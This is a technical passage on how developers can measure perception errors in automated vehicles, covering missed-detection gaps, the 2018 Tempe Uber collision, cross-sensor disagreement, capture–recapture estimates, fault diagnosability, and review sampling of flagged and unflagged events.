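Koopman warns that ride-through can hide a problem. Missing one frame in ten may be harmless if the misses are scattered, but they may cluster on certain objects or in certain surroundings. He recommends recording how often the tracker bridges missing detections and for how long.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row starting at a given frame is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Now suppose that a miss follows a miss 80% of the time. The probability becomes 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.04, which is 4,000 times higher. The average miss rate is still 10% if a miss follows a successful detection 2.2% of the time. Over 1,000 frames, or 100 seconds of tracking, the two detectors would produce these averages:

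| | Independent misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 100 | 100 |
| Separate gaps | 90 | 20 |
| Average length of a gap | 1.1 frames | 5 frames |
| Gaps of at least 5 frames | 0.009 | 8.2 |
| Gaps of at least 17 frames | almost none | 0.56 |

In the example from the first section, the car has only 17 frames before it must brake for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. The detector with clustered misses would have a gap that long about once every three minutes of tracking. Both detectors would score the same on an SPI for miss rate, and the more dangerous one would score better on an SPI for the number of gaps.

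The SPI should track gap lengths. It might, for example, allow a gap of five or more frames in at most one of 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian within 40 metres. The log has to include the frames that ride-through bridged, because the final object list will show an unbroken track across them. It also has to include tracks that ended while the object was in open view, because the gap that followed may never have closed.

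Counting gaps of at least five frames gives earlier warning than waiting for rare long ones. In the clustered example, about one in 15 of these gaps lasts at least 17 frames, so a developer could estimate the number of long gaps from the number of shorter ones. That estimate fails if some objects are much harder to detect than others. The detector might miss a person lying in the road for the whole approach, even if it recovers quickly from its other misses.

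Ride-through also depends on accurate prediction. *BeyondSight* (2026), a paper on end-to-end driving models that remember hidden objects, reports how far off the reconstructed positions were for objects temporarily out of sight. The average error was 0.14 metres over the first two seconds and 1.11 metres after four to six seconds, when one position in ten was off by more than 3 metres. Bridging a short gap is therefore usually safe, unless the pedestrian changes direction before being detected again.

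### The 2018 collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the collision, and its final report is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Press accounts of the investigation give this sequence:

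- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The radar detected her before she entered the car's lane, and the system classified her as a vehicle, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*.
- **The next few seconds:** The lidar detected her repeatedly, but her class kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the system reset its tracking at each change, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.
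- **1.5 seconds before impact:** She was partly in the car's lane. The system planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object.
- **1.2 seconds before impact:** The system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that it was by then too late to brake and avoid her.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, since a car travelling at 70 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 3.2 seconds. But a tracker needs several positions to estimate speed and direction, and each reset discarded the positions it had collected. The safety driver was watching a video and did not see her in time. A metric that counted detections would have scored most of the approach as a success.

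Frequent class changes would have been a clear warning, but only if the developer had counted them across tracks. If the software opens a new track whenever the class changes, every track has exactly one class, so the number of class changes per track is always zero. To count these changes, the developer has to link detections by position, independently of the tracker's own identities. Kang and Raghavan's street-camera assertions do this by giving a box the same identity for as long as it persists through the video.

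Investigators also found that Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so fixing the tracker alone might not have been enough. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later changed the software and told the investigators that, by its own estimate, the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

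### Errors that leave no trace in a track

Occlusion is the main source of false alarms. When a lorry passes between the car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's track may break even though the detector worked correctly. A developer can exclude breaks from the count when another tracked object blocked the line of sight, but this also excludes real errors if that object was a false detection. Confirming that a particular break was an error requires reconstructing the scene.

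Smoothing can improve track indicators without improving detection. Wang and colleagues' tracker never deletes a track and keeps predicting where a hidden object will be. Compared with a baseline that used the same detections and differed mainly in deleting tracks, it cut vehicle identity switches from 2,891 to 114, but the share of missed vehicles barely moved, from 33.5% to 33.4%. An SPI based on identity switches would have improved 25-fold while the cars detected practically nothing more. Developers should therefore calculate track indicators from the raw detections, or at least recalculate the indicators for old logs with the new tracker before comparing versions.

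A stable track can still be wrong. In Koopman and Widen's example, the track followed only the front half of an articulated bus. A shrub that perception consistently labels as a pedestrian will also have a stable track.

The most serious gap in this approach is objects that perception never detects, because they have no track to check. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) looks for signs of such misses inside the detector. Its monitor records summary statistics of the activations (the intermediate values in the detector's neural network). A second, small network examines these statistics four frames at a time and is trained to recognise frames in which the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. The monitor needs labels for training but not on the road.

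The monitor ranked a frame with a miss above a frame without one 70.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only single frames scored 68.6%, so temporal information helped only a little. The detector's confidence scores did worse than guessing, at 43.6%, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores.

This is too weak for an alarm in an individual car. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. Since about 15% of the test frames contained a miss, only 18% of the alarms would be right, barely better than flagging frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own. A rise in alarms averaged over a fleet could still show that something had changed if the rate of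 false alarms stayed constant in new surroundings, but that is hard to verify without labels.

### Models without explicit tracks

An end-to-end model that turns camera images directly into a planned path has no object list, so a developer cannot count gaps or class changes in it. The developer can instead monitor the planned path, the model's internal representations or the written explanation that some recent models give for each decision.

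Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested the last option on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an open model that writes a short explanation before each planned path. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths in simulation and judged them by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. One, for example, described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead.

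Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not match. Of those 26 paths, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. An automated monitor that also received lane information found most of the unsafe mismatches, though false alarms were common. The link between mismatches and unsafe paths is based on only nine unsafe paths, and it applies only after people have removed the unreliable explanations. After deployment, a developer would first have to detect the unreliable explanations automatically, and these are the most likely to contain perception errors.

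*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for named objects by applying temporal rules directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents sensor data. The monitor agreed well with ground truth in tests on robots that handle objects, a much more controlled setting than a city street.

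The planned path can flicker too. If a model alternates between braking and continuing every few frames, its interpretation of the scene is probably unstable. A developer can count these reversals without labels, but the count can miss perception failures, because a model that fails to detect a pedestrian at all may plan a smooth path through where she is standing.

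## Disagreement between sensors

If the camera never detects a pedestrian, there is no camera track to check, but the lidar may have tracked her across the road. Comparing the two sensor channels can therefore reveal objects that one sensor missed completely, which track indicators cannot do. The comparison needs no labels or safety driver, but it fails when every channel misses the same object.

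### Matching objects between channels

A comparison starts with two object lists from the same moment. Antonante and colleagues tested their monitor on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, where it compares the lists in three steps:

1. **Restrict the area.** The monitor keeps only objects that are in both sensors' fields of view and within 5 metres of a drivable lane. Without this step, a lidar that covers every direction would constantly disagree with a camera that covers 50 degrees.
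2. **Compare the counts.** If the two lists differ in length, at least one channel has missed an object or reported a ghost.
3. **Pair the objects.** The monitor pairs objects so that the distances between partners are as small as possible. It reports a position error if two partners are at least 2.5 metres apart, and a classification error if their labels differ.

Comparing object counts is a crude test. If the camera misses one pedestrian and the lidar misses another, their lists have the same length and the test passes. An SPI for missed detections should instead count the objects in each list that have no nearby match in the other.

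With more than two sensors, the tracks have to be grouped instead of paired. In *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2021) first track the objects, then use a clustering algorithm to group tracks from different sensors, and then reduce the result to a yes or no for each sensor. The estimates later in this section all start from records of this kind.

### Disagreement when nothing is wrong

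Sensors often disagree for harmless reasons. A roof-mounted lidar can detect a pedestrian behind a parked car that blocks a lower camera's view. At 30 metres, a traffic cone may reflect only a few laser pulses but still be clear in the camera image. If the sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a car moving at 50 km/h appears in two places 1.4 metres apart. A developer therefore needs to know the normal rate of disagreement before setting a threshold.

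In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes recordings and noted whether each one detected each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their figures imply that the lidar detector missed 36% of the cones that the camera detector found, but only 6% of the trucks. A fleet that drives through more roadworks will therefore log more camera-only detections even if neither detector has changed.

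Disagreement also varies with distance and direction. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, at 11.3% of labelled objects, and fell to 3.8% beyond 50 metres. The lidar detector outperformed the camera detector by 7 percentage points in front of the vehicle and by 20 points behind it, probably because the rear camera has a wider lens. A developer should calculate disagreement separately for each object class, distance band and viewing direction, or a change in traffic will look like a change in perception. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or light, so a developer would have to use other data to establish normal disagreement rates in rain and darkness.

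### Measuring each channel separately

Sensor fusion can hide a failing channel, just as a majority vote can. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, review fusion methods that compensate for a degraded sensor, and point out that these methods do not identify which sensor is faulty or why.

Koopman therefore recommends counting missed and false detections for each channel, each combination of channels, and the fused output. The counts for combinations test whether the channels fail independently, as the pedestrian budget assumes. In a car with three channels, the camera and lidar may both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects. If the car brakes for her, the driving record shows nothing unusual, but the shared miss is still evidence against independence.

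A few such events are enough to cast doubt on the assumption of independence. Under the budget's assumptions, the camera and lidar should both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. Over 200,000 encounters, we would expect 0.2 joint misses, and the probability of three or more is about one in 900. A developer who finds three pedestrians that only the radar tracked should first check the recordings for radar ghosts. If the pedestrians were real, the developer should reject either the assumed miss rates or the assumption of independence.

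### Capture–recapture

Estimating how many objects every channel missed is harder. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population.

For two sensors, the camera's detections are the first catch and the lidar's are the second. If the sensors miss objects independently, the camera detects the same share of the lidar's objects as of all objects:

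both / lidar = camera / *N*, so *N* = camera × lidar / both,

where *N* is the unknown total. Subtracting the objects that at least one sensor detected leaves the joint misses:

neither = camera only × lidar only / both.

Consider an illustrative case with 1,000 real objects:

| | Lidar detects | Lidar misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera detects** | 940 | 20 | 960 |
| **Camera misses** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
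| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The log contains 970 of the 1,000 objects, because neither sensor recorded the other 30. Capture–recapture estimates the total as 960 × 950 / 940, or about 970.2, which implies 0.2 joint misses instead of 30. The estimated miss rates for each sensor are also too low. The camera missed 10 of the 950 objects the lidar detected, which gives a rate of about 1%, but its true rate is 4%. The lidar's estimated rate is about 2%, and its true rate is 5%.

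Capture–recapture assumes that the camera is as likely to detect an object the lidar missed as one the lidar detected. That assumption fails here, because the camera detects 99% of the objects the lidar detected (940 of 950) but only 40% of those the lidar missed (20 of 50). Small, distant and partly hidden objects are hard for both sensors to detect. When misses coincide more often than chance would predict, capture–recapture always underestimates the number of objects both sensors missed, which makes the system look safer than it is.

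Splitting the data into groups sometimes solves the problem. Suppose each sensor detects 99% of 900 pedestrians in open view and 50% of 100 partly hidden ones, and the sensors fail independently within each group. About 25 pedestrians, nearly all of them partly hidden, are missed by both sensors. A single estimate for all 1,000 puts that number at about one, but separate estimates for the two groups add up to about 25. Splitting works here because the log can record whether a detected pedestrian was partly hidden. It does not work if the log omits the relevant difference, such as an unusual posture, or if neither sensor ever detects anyone in one of the groups.

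### How often camera and lidar miss the same objects

Cao and colleagues' labels make it possible to test capture–recapture on real recordings. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the formula to the three preceding columns of detections, as a developer without labels would have to do. All figures are percentages of the labelled objects.

| Distance | Both detect | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither (labels) | Neither (capture–recapture) |
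|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 5.6 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 6.9 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 3.7 |
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 5.1 |

The two detectors jointly missed 31.2% of the objects. Given their individual miss rates, they would have jointly missed 21% if their misses were independent. Capture–recapture gives an estimate of only 5.1%, because it also relies on individual miss rates inferred from the incomplete log. Splitting by distance barely helps, since the estimate is below 7% in every band. Beyond 50 metres, the estimate falls to 3.7%, although the detectors jointly missed more than half of the objects.

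These miss rates are much higher than a production vehicle's should be. Cao and colleagues used research detectors and counted objects at all distances, including heavily hidden ones. They also counted a detection only if its box, viewed from above, overlapped the labelled box by more than 30%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. For a pedestrian in a box 70 cm wide, a sideways position error of 40 cm is enough to make the detection a miss. But even within 10 metres, where these problems are smaller, the detectors jointly missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent.

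A developer could try to correct the estimate with a dependence factor *θ*:

neither = *θ* × camera only × lidar only / both.

If the sensors' misses are independent, *θ* is 1. For the 1,000 objects it is 141, and in Cao and colleagues' data it is about 6. The log does not contain *θ*, so the developer has to estimate it from labelled data and assume that it is the same in the field. This is a strong assumption, because even within Cao and colleagues' data *θ* rises from 2.6 at less than 10 metres to 15.6 beyond 50 metres. If fog changes *θ* as much as distance does, using a value from clear weather could make the estimate of joint misses several times too low.

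### Models with a hidden object state

Capture–recapture also assumes that every detection is real. Latent-class models drop this assumption by treating whether an object is present as a hidden state and estimating it together with the sensors' error rates. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes such a model, developed at the Technical University of Munich and Audi.

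At each time step, a given area near the car either contains an object or does not. Each sensor reports yes or no, so *n* sensors can produce 2ⁿ patterns of answers. The model's parameters determine how often each pattern is expected to occur. They include the probability that the area contains an object, each sensor's probabilities of detecting a real object and of reporting one that is not there, and the dependence between the sensors' errors. Bayesian estimation starts with a range of plausible values for these parameters and narrows it as data accumulate.

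The number of sensors limits how many unknowns can be estimated. Two sensors produce four patterns, but because the frequencies add up to 100%, they provide only three independent numbers. That is too few for the five unknowns that exist even when errors are independent. Three sensors provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if errors are independent, but leaves no data to check independence or estimate how strongly errors are related. That requires either assumptions or more sensors.

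In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019), the method recovered the correct error rates from synthetic data when its model of the dependence between sensors was adequate. Berk and colleagues say the main challenge is checking without ground truth whether the model is adequate. If the model has as many unknowns as the data has independent numbers, a developer can't check this just by driving more, because a wrong model fits a larger log of the same patterns equally well.

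Two later studies used real sensor data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's estimates for five overlapping sensors with a reference from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match the reference exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reported close estimates on Waymo's public dataset with some parameter settings but not with others. In the field, a developer would not know which settings were right. An estimate that is correct only to an order of magnitude can't show whether a channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 or one in 300.

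### Why weak dependence matters

Independence between sensors reduces the testing needed to show that the whole system is reliable. Berk and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the example of three sensors whose outputs are combined by voting, with a target of one perception error per billion hours for the whole system. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2 billion hours of driving without an error. If the sensors err independently, the system can meet the target with each sensor making about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours, a rate that takes on the order of 1,000 hours to demonstrate. If their errors always coincide, each sensor has to meet the target for the whole system, so the required testing is not reduced.

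Berk and colleagues argue that cameras, lidars and radars work on different physical principles, so their errors should be only weakly dependent. But even weak dependence can be expensive. If two channels each miss a share *p* of pedestrians and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then

joint miss rate = *p*² + *ρ*(*p* − *p*²).

If each channel misses one in 1,000 pedestrian encounters, the limit in the pedestrian budget, a correlation of 0.01 between their misses raises the joint misses from one to 11 per million encounters. In Cao and colleagues' data, the correlation over all objects is about 0.4, which shows that using sensors with different physical principles is not enough to justify multiplying their miss rates. That value comes from single frames and includes many distant objects, so it does not apply directly to sustained misses of nearby pedestrians.

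### What a third channel adds

A third channel can reveal objects that the other two both missed. Suppose a radar detects 900 of the 1,000 objects in the earlier case, including 15 of the 30 that the camera and lidar both missed. The log now contains 985 objects, and the 15 that only the radar detected are far more than we would expect if camera and lidar errors were independent.

The other 15 are still missing from the log. The radar detected 885 of the 970 objects that the camera or lidar had found, or 91%. An analyst who assumed that it also detected 91% of the objects both had missed would conclude that only one or two were still missing. The radar corrects much of the original error, but the estimate of what remains depends on a new assumption, that the radar's detections are independent of those of the other two sensors combined. This may not hold, because some objects, such as a person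 lying in the road, may be difficult for all three to detect.

### Identifying the faulty channel

When two channels disagree, the developer also needs to know which one is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) addresses this problem with a theory from the 1960s about computers that test one another. Each unit is a point in a graph, and each test is a line from one unit to another. The test results from a healthy unit are correct, while those from a faulty unit may be right or wrong.

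In their example, five units form a ring and each tests the next. Suppose the only failed test is unit 5's test of unit 1. If at most one unit is faulty, it must be unit 1, because unit 4 would have detected a fault in unit 5. If two may be faulty, the same results could also mean that units 1 and 2 are both faulty and unit 1 wrongly passed unit 2. The test results can therefore always be used to identify one faulty unit, but not always two.

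The structure of the graph determines this limit. To guarantee the identification of up to *t* faulty units, a system must meet three conditions:

- It has at least 2*t* + 1 units.
- At least *t* other units test each unit.
- Every sufficiently large group of units tests enough units outside the group. Exactly, for each whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, every group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* units must test more than *p* units outside it, where *n* is the total number of units.

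A car with two channels can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which channel is wrong. Three channels that all check one another can identify one faulty channel. If two fail in the same way, their outputs match and the healthy third channel looks faulty. Identifying any two faulty channels would take at least five channels.

In their later experiments with Apollo, Antonante and colleagues compared the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and fusion modules. The monitor checked each of the six pairs of outputs for missed or false detections, wrong positions and wrong classes, a total of 18 tests. In simulated scenarios that recreated realistic failures, some of their algorithms identified faults more accurately than common baselines. Adding tests that compared successive frames improved the results slightly. Four outputs are still only enough to guarantee identifying one faulty output, and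 the fusion output isn't independent because it depends on the other three.

The guarantee also requires that a test fails whenever exactly one of the two outputs is wrong. Real tests sometimes miss an error or raise a false alarm, so Antonante and colleagues developed a probabilistic version that learns how reliable each test is from examples with known faults. Their bound on the expected number of mistakes this version makes applies only if those examples come from the same distribution as the faults in the field. Labelled simulations can supply many examples, but a developer would have to show that fog or an unfamiliar vehicle affects the simulated and real sensors in the same way.

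### Comparing complete driving systems

A developer can also compare the outputs of two complete driving systems. *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares two research systems, LAV and TFUSE, on routes through six towns in the CARLA simulator. The thesis builds on Daruma, the chipmaker NXP's method for comparing redundant driving systems. Its SPIs cover localisation, object detection, trajectory planning and overall driving behaviour, and each has a threshold.

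The software combined these SPIs to flag three hazardous scenarios: the car following another vehicle too closely, another vehicle following the car too closely, and inconsistent estimates of the car's own position. It identified examples of all three but also raised false alarms and missed some hazards. Selva Kumar concluded that the driving systems needed better perception and localisation and that the thresholds needed to be tuned to each system.

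Two incidents from the simulations show problems with comparing object lists. In one town, both systems missed a bicycle, so comparing their lists could not reveal the error. In another, the difference in object counts exceeded its threshold because LAV had detected objects on the sidewalk. Ignoring the sidewalk would prevent such alarms but would also exclude pedestrians about to step into the road.

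The thesis also proposes using the software to export the flagged events as scenario files, which engineers can rerun in a simulator to look for the cause. A file built from the two systems' object lists would leave out the bicycle that both missed.

### Common-mode failures

In a common-mode failure, one cause affects several channels at once. The cause can be physical, such as fog, which scatters light and weakens both camera images and lidar returns. The two channels may then miss the same distant pedestrians and still agree about nearby ones, so the rate of disagreement hardly changes. Radar is much less sensitive to fog, so a rise in radar-only tracks would be a better warning, as would a drop in the distance at which new camera and lidar tracks begin.

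Glare from a low sun mainly affects cameras, so comparing camera and lidar data should reveal it. Comparing cameras with one another may not reveal it, because several cameras that face the sun can fail together.

Other common causes come from development. Antonante and colleagues note that if two classifiers trained on similar data assign the same wrong label, comparing their outputs can't reveal the error. Shared labels can cause the same problem across sensors. For example, a developer might train both the lidar and the camera network on boxes that labellers drew in the lidar data. If the labellers left out people in wheelchairs, both networks may fail to detect them, even though they are clearly visible in the images and the point clouds.

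Possenti and colleagues classify sensor faults by origin as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or synergistic (a combination of faults). This can help a developer look for causes that several channels share, such as a software update that changes the timing of all the sensors. They also released a toolkit with 94 routines for adding artificial faults to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). Each fault has four levels of severity.

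A developer could use such a toolkit to test a disagreement SPI before relying on it. Degrading only the camera data in a labelled recording should increase disagreement. If the developer degrades camera and lidar data together, they can use the labels to count the additional joint misses and check whether the SPI reacts to any of them. Possenti and colleagues illustrate how the faults change the sensor data but do not measure how detectors or SPIs respond. The test would cover only faults that someone has thought of and can simulate realistically.

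### Camera-only vehicles

If an automated vehicle has cameras but no lidar or radar, its developers can compare cameras with overlapping views, which can reveal a dirty lens or a failed image sensor. But darkness affects all the cameras at once, and glare affects those facing the same way. If the cameras also use the same neural network, they will tend to misinterpret the same unusual object. The outputs of six cameras are therefore not independent in the sense of the diagnosability theory.

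A second network trained on different data can check the first on the same images. It may recognise a posture that the first network has not learned, but it can't recover a pedestrian who is lost in an overexposed part of the image. The car's computing power limits the size of the second network. A developer can avoid that limit by uploading selected recordings and analysing them later with a larger model.

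The developer can also fit lidar to a small part of the fleet and use it only for measurement. This checks the cameras against a physically different sensor without the cost of a lidar in every car. The measured disagreement applies to the rest of the fleet only if the equipped cars use the same camera software and drive in similar places and weather. It still leaves out every object that both the cameras and the lidar miss.

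## Checking flagged events against reconstructed ground truth

A lidar track with no camera match could be a pedestrian that the camera missed or a shrub misclassified as a pedestrian in the lidar data. Broken tracks and takeovers by safety drivers are also ambiguous. To confirm an error, the developer has to use recorded data to reconstruct what was in the scene. To calculate an error rate, the developer also has to estimate how many errors were not flagged.

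### Choosing what to record

An automated car produces more sensor data than it can store or transmit, so software on the car has to choose what to keep. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle et al., 2026) describes several kinds of trigger for this. A rule-based trigger compares a signal with a limit, such as a deceleration of 5 m/s². A semantic trigger detects a concept, such as a wheelchair in the camera image. An error-based trigger detects a difference between expected and observed behaviour. One version is shadow mode, in which a second driving system runs without controlling the car and the recorder saves data when the two systems disagree. Other triggers save scenes that are rare in the existing training data.

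*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes how a car evaluates such triggers. A cache holds the latest sensor and vehicle data. Each trigger combines yes-or-no conditions, for example that a person is in view and the car is moving. If new data satisfy any trigger, the software saves the cache and records which trigger fired.

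To study a missed detection, engineers also need recordings of the seconds before and after the alarm, which take up memory. According to *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), most event recorders stop recording when their memory is full, and others overwrite the oldest data. Both kinds may lose the most valuable recording, so some newer designs rank events and keep the most important ones.

A trigger that requires a detected person cannot fire for a person the detector missed. The choice of triggers therefore limits which errors anyone can later confirm.

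### Reconstructing the scene from later frames

The car has to interpret each frame immediately. A model in a data centre can be much larger and can use frames from after the event. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe a method from Waymo that works on lidar recordings:

1. A large detector combines five successive scans and repeats the detection with the scene rotated to ten different angles.
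2. A tracker links the resulting boxes over the whole recording.
3. The software collects all the lidar points that belong to each track.
4. If the object never moved, a network merges its points from all frames and fits a single box. If it moved, another network refines each box using the frames before and after.

Suppose the car missed a pedestrian at 40 metres but detected her at 15. The offline model can follow her track backwards into earlier frames, where only a few laser pulses reached her. The time between the start of this track and the start of the on-board track is how long the car missed her. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed the system in *Once Detected, Never Lost* to complete an object's whole track if it detects the object at any moment.

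*MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, keeps the on-board tracker's output unchanged and revises a copy in a second pass, so a developer can compare the two versions directly. On a set of KITTI recordings, the second pass reduced breaks in car tracks from 449 to 68. However, it used the same detections as the on-board tracker, and Ahuja and colleagues note that refinement "cannot manufacture detections it was not given".

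Later frames also help locate hidden objects. In *BeyondSight*, positions interpolated between two sightings were off by 0.24 metres on average, compared with 0.56 metres for extrapolated positions.

Qi and colleagues asked three experienced labellers to relabel five recordings, and compared both the new labels and the offline model's boxes with the published labels. *DetZero* (2023) later used the same five recordings. The table shows average precision, a score that rewards finding more objects and penalises false detections:

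| Vehicle labels | 3D boxes, at least 70% overlap | Boxes seen from above, at least 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Human relabelling | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| Qi and colleagues | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| *DetZero* | 90.2 | 90.0 |

Offline labelling of vehicles can therefore match or beat an average human labeller. But the comparison covers only five recordings of about 20 seconds each, and it leaves out pedestrians. Qi and colleagues found that their model missed some people who were sitting and some largely hidden objects. *DetZero* produced fewer labels for distant pedestrians than human labellers did.

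### Human review and causes

People make the final decision in difficult cases, but their labels have gaps too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had experts check images from four public datasets for missing labels. The original labels omitted 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that the original labels marked as "don't care". A new procedure with at least 11 annotators per object reduced these rates to 3.8% and 11.6%. Most objects missing from the original labels were small, partly hidden or in dense groups.

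Reviewers may also accept a suggested label when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues found this bias in some datasets, but it was weak or absent in KITTI. A developer can test for it by giving some reviewers the recording without boxes and by mixing unflagged events into the queue.

If there are too many alarms to review, the developer can start with the most dangerous. For false detections, Kaul and colleagues multiply the duration of the error by the average braking it would call for. One false detection about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and scored 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h of unnecessary speed loss. This ranking helps find severe errors, but the share of real errors among the top-ranked alarms does not apply to the rest. Estimating an error rate requires reviewing either a random sample of the alarms or all of them.

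After confirming an error, engineers can replay the recording through the software version that was on the car and find the step where the pedestrian disappeared. If the camera and lidar both detected her but the object list omits her, the error arose in tracking or fusion. If neither detected her, the engineers look for a triggering condition, such as an unusual posture or a wet lens.

Waymo describes an automated version of this process, in which an AI system called the Critic examines the millions of miles the company's cars drive each week and leaves the most complex cases to engineers. Automatic labellers then categorise the selected data. This is the company's own account, and neither of its two posts on the Critic reports how many errors the system misses. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, described the first post as an attempt to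 build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

### Estimating the errors that raised no alarm

Suppose a fleet has 10 million pedestrian encounters and its triggers flag 1,000 of them. Reviewers examine all 1,000 and confirm 300 errors, so 30% of the flags were correct. They then examine a random sample of 10,000 unflagged encounters and find two errors.

| | Encounters | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
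|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| **Unflagged** | 9,999,000 | 10,000 | 2 | about 2,000 |

Two errors in 10,000 imply about 2,000 in all the unflagged encounters. The share of errors that the triggers caught is then

300 / (300 + 2,000) ≈ 13%.

A developer who counted only the confirmed alarms would report 30 errors per million encounters, when the best estimate is 230.

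That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two events. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 240 to 7,200 unflagged errors, so the triggers may have caught anywhere from 4% to 55% of all errors. Even with no errors in the sample, the fleet could still have had about 3,000. A sample of 100,000 with 20 errors would narrow the range for the share caught to between 9% and 20%. But reviewing it at one minute per encounter would take one person about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year.

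Sampling more heavily where errors are likely makes better use of review time. Suppose 5% of the unflagged encounters take place on unlit roads and contain 80% of the unflagged errors. If the developer spends half of the 10,000 reviews on those encounters and weights the results accordingly, the standard error of the estimated error total falls from about 1,400 to about 960. The other half must still cover the remaining encounters, since each error found among them represents about 1,900 errors in the fleet.

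Without a random sample, the developer can't tell whether a fall in confirmed errors after an update comes from better perception or from less sensitive triggers. Adding more triggers doesn't resolve this, because they may all miss the same kind of error.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) used automatic methods to flag suspicious pedestrian labels in KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes, and separately had people search for every visible pedestrian. Even the best methods missed up to 66% of the label errors, which reviewing only the flagged labels would not have revealed.

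A random sample of logged encounters omits every pedestrian the car missed completely, because the car logs an encounter only if it detects the pedestrian. The developer should sample driving time instead, but most of it contains no relevant pedestrian. At 30 mph, a 20-second clip covers a sixth of a mile. With one encounter every 10 miles, as in the pedestrian budget, reviewers would need to watch about 600,000 clips to see 10,000 encounters. An offline model can discard the empty clips, but it will also discard clips with pedestrians it fails to detect.

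Random sampling can't verify the pedestrian budget. If the fleet exactly met the limit of one sustained miss per million encounters, a sample of 10,000 encounters would have about a 1% chance of containing a sustained miss. Sampling is more useful for measuring shorter, more common errors and for finding out how many of them the triggers catch.

### Errors shared by the on-board and offline models

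Suppose an offline model replaces the human reviewers and misses half of the on-board system's errors. It would find only one error in the random sample of 10,000, so the estimate of unflagged errors would fall to 1,000. The triggers would then appear to catch 23% of errors instead of 13%, and an offline model that missed more errors would inflate that figure further.

Both models use data from the same sensors and may also learn from the same labels. *STELLAR* (2026) describes an offline model that learned from a hand-labelled part of a driving dataset and then labelled the rest to train other models. The offline model can therefore pass any omissions in the hand labels on to those models.

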